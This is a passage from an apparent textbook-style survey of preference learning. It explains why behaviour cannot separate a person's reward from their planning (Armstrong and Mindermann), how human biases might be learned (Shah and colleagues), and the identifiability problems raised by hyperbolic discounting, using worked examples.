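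The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the person's set of options with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, provided the person would demonstrate the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely but can still go wrong, as the peanut example shows.

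A robot can detect its mistake if the person does something its assumptions rule out. Otherwise it may have no warning. In another test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered other paths. This small difference alone produced a regret of 0.666.

### When the agent's way of planning is unknown

All these learners assume a known model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. People have biases that no simple model captures, so we might want to infer how they plan as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from how it plans, even with a preference for simple explanations.

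We can represent an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward into the observed policy. Any reward fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce that policy. So whatever policy a learner chooses when it has to act for the agent, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

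A preference for simplicity would normally rule out contrived explanations, but here the contrived pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a short addition to produce the policy.
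2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce a contrived pair, such as a reward of zero and a planner that always follows that policy.
3. The contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

The shortest program for the policy may well contain the person's real reward and real way of planning. The contrived pair treats both as part of its planner, so watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem.

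Like any argument from description length, this one depends on the programming language, and it shows only that contrived pairs are about as short as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair we would consider reasonable is much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so the policy alone probably doesn't determine the reasonable explanation.

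Another of their results doesn't depend on this conjecture. For any planner and reward that together fit a person's behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and use a planner that reverses it back before choosing actions. The new pair fits equally well and is almost as short to describe, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether the person likes something or hates it.

The two-state world shows which restrictions help. Suppose the agent always goes to s1. We could require its reward to depend only on the state, or require that always going to s1 give it more reward than choosing at random would.

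| How the agent plans | Reward | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term reward | 1 for each step in s1 | Neither |
| Goes to s1 whatever its reward is | 0 everywhere | Better than random |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for each move to s1 | State-only |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for each move to s1 | Both |
| Minimises long-term reward | −1 for each step in s1 | Better than random |

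The third explanation pairs a multiple of reward B with a planner that ignores the future. A state-only restriction excludes it but not the last explanation, in which the agent hates s1 and plans as badly as possible. In general, if only the reward is restricted, behaviour can't rule out any of the remaining rewards, because each fits the behaviour with some planner. A useful restriction has to connect the reward with the behaviour, as the requirement to beat random choice does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

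### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask how little a learner needs to assume. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that explains the behaviour as a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

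Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always minimises the opposite of their reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward in some tasks. In the second case, the learner can use those tasks to learn how the person plans, and then infer the reward in the others.

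Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated agents that were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about the results of their actions. A neural network represented the agent's planner. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccurate planning cancelled out the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. They conclude that learners will need a mixture of known biases and data for the foreseeable future. Better networks than those available in 2019 could change this conclusion, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

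An agent's bias can help the learner infer its reward if the learner knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever its reward weights are, so the learner can infer nothing about them from its behaviour. An overly optimistic agent risks the hole to reach whichever prize it values more, so the learner can tell which prize that is.

### People who discount hyperbolically

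Sometimes even a correct model of a bias isn't enough. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. They can also go home for 0 before buying or before exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying looks worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

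Only exponential discounting never leads to such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that for other kinds of discounting, behaviour generally doesn't identify the reward well enough to determine an optimal policy. With exponential discounting, even an optimal agent's behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment.

The gym example shows how a false assumption can lead a learner to the wrong reward. Suppose the person chooses noisily, with temperature 1, and always expects to stick to their current plan. They buy the membership with probability 0.731 and then exercise with probability 0.269. Someone who gets 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards would behave exactly the same way. But at the start, the first person's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, while the second's is to buy it and go home. A learner that wrongly assumes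 exponential discounting and Boltzmann-rational choice must infer that the person enjoys buying memberships, whatever γ it uses.

A restriction on the reward can help here, because the learner knows how the person plans. If it also knows that the membership costs 1 and brings no pleasure in itself, the two probabilities determine the other rewards, which are −16 and 30. But if it wrongly assumes the membership is free, it infers −10 and 18, which fit the behaviour just as well.
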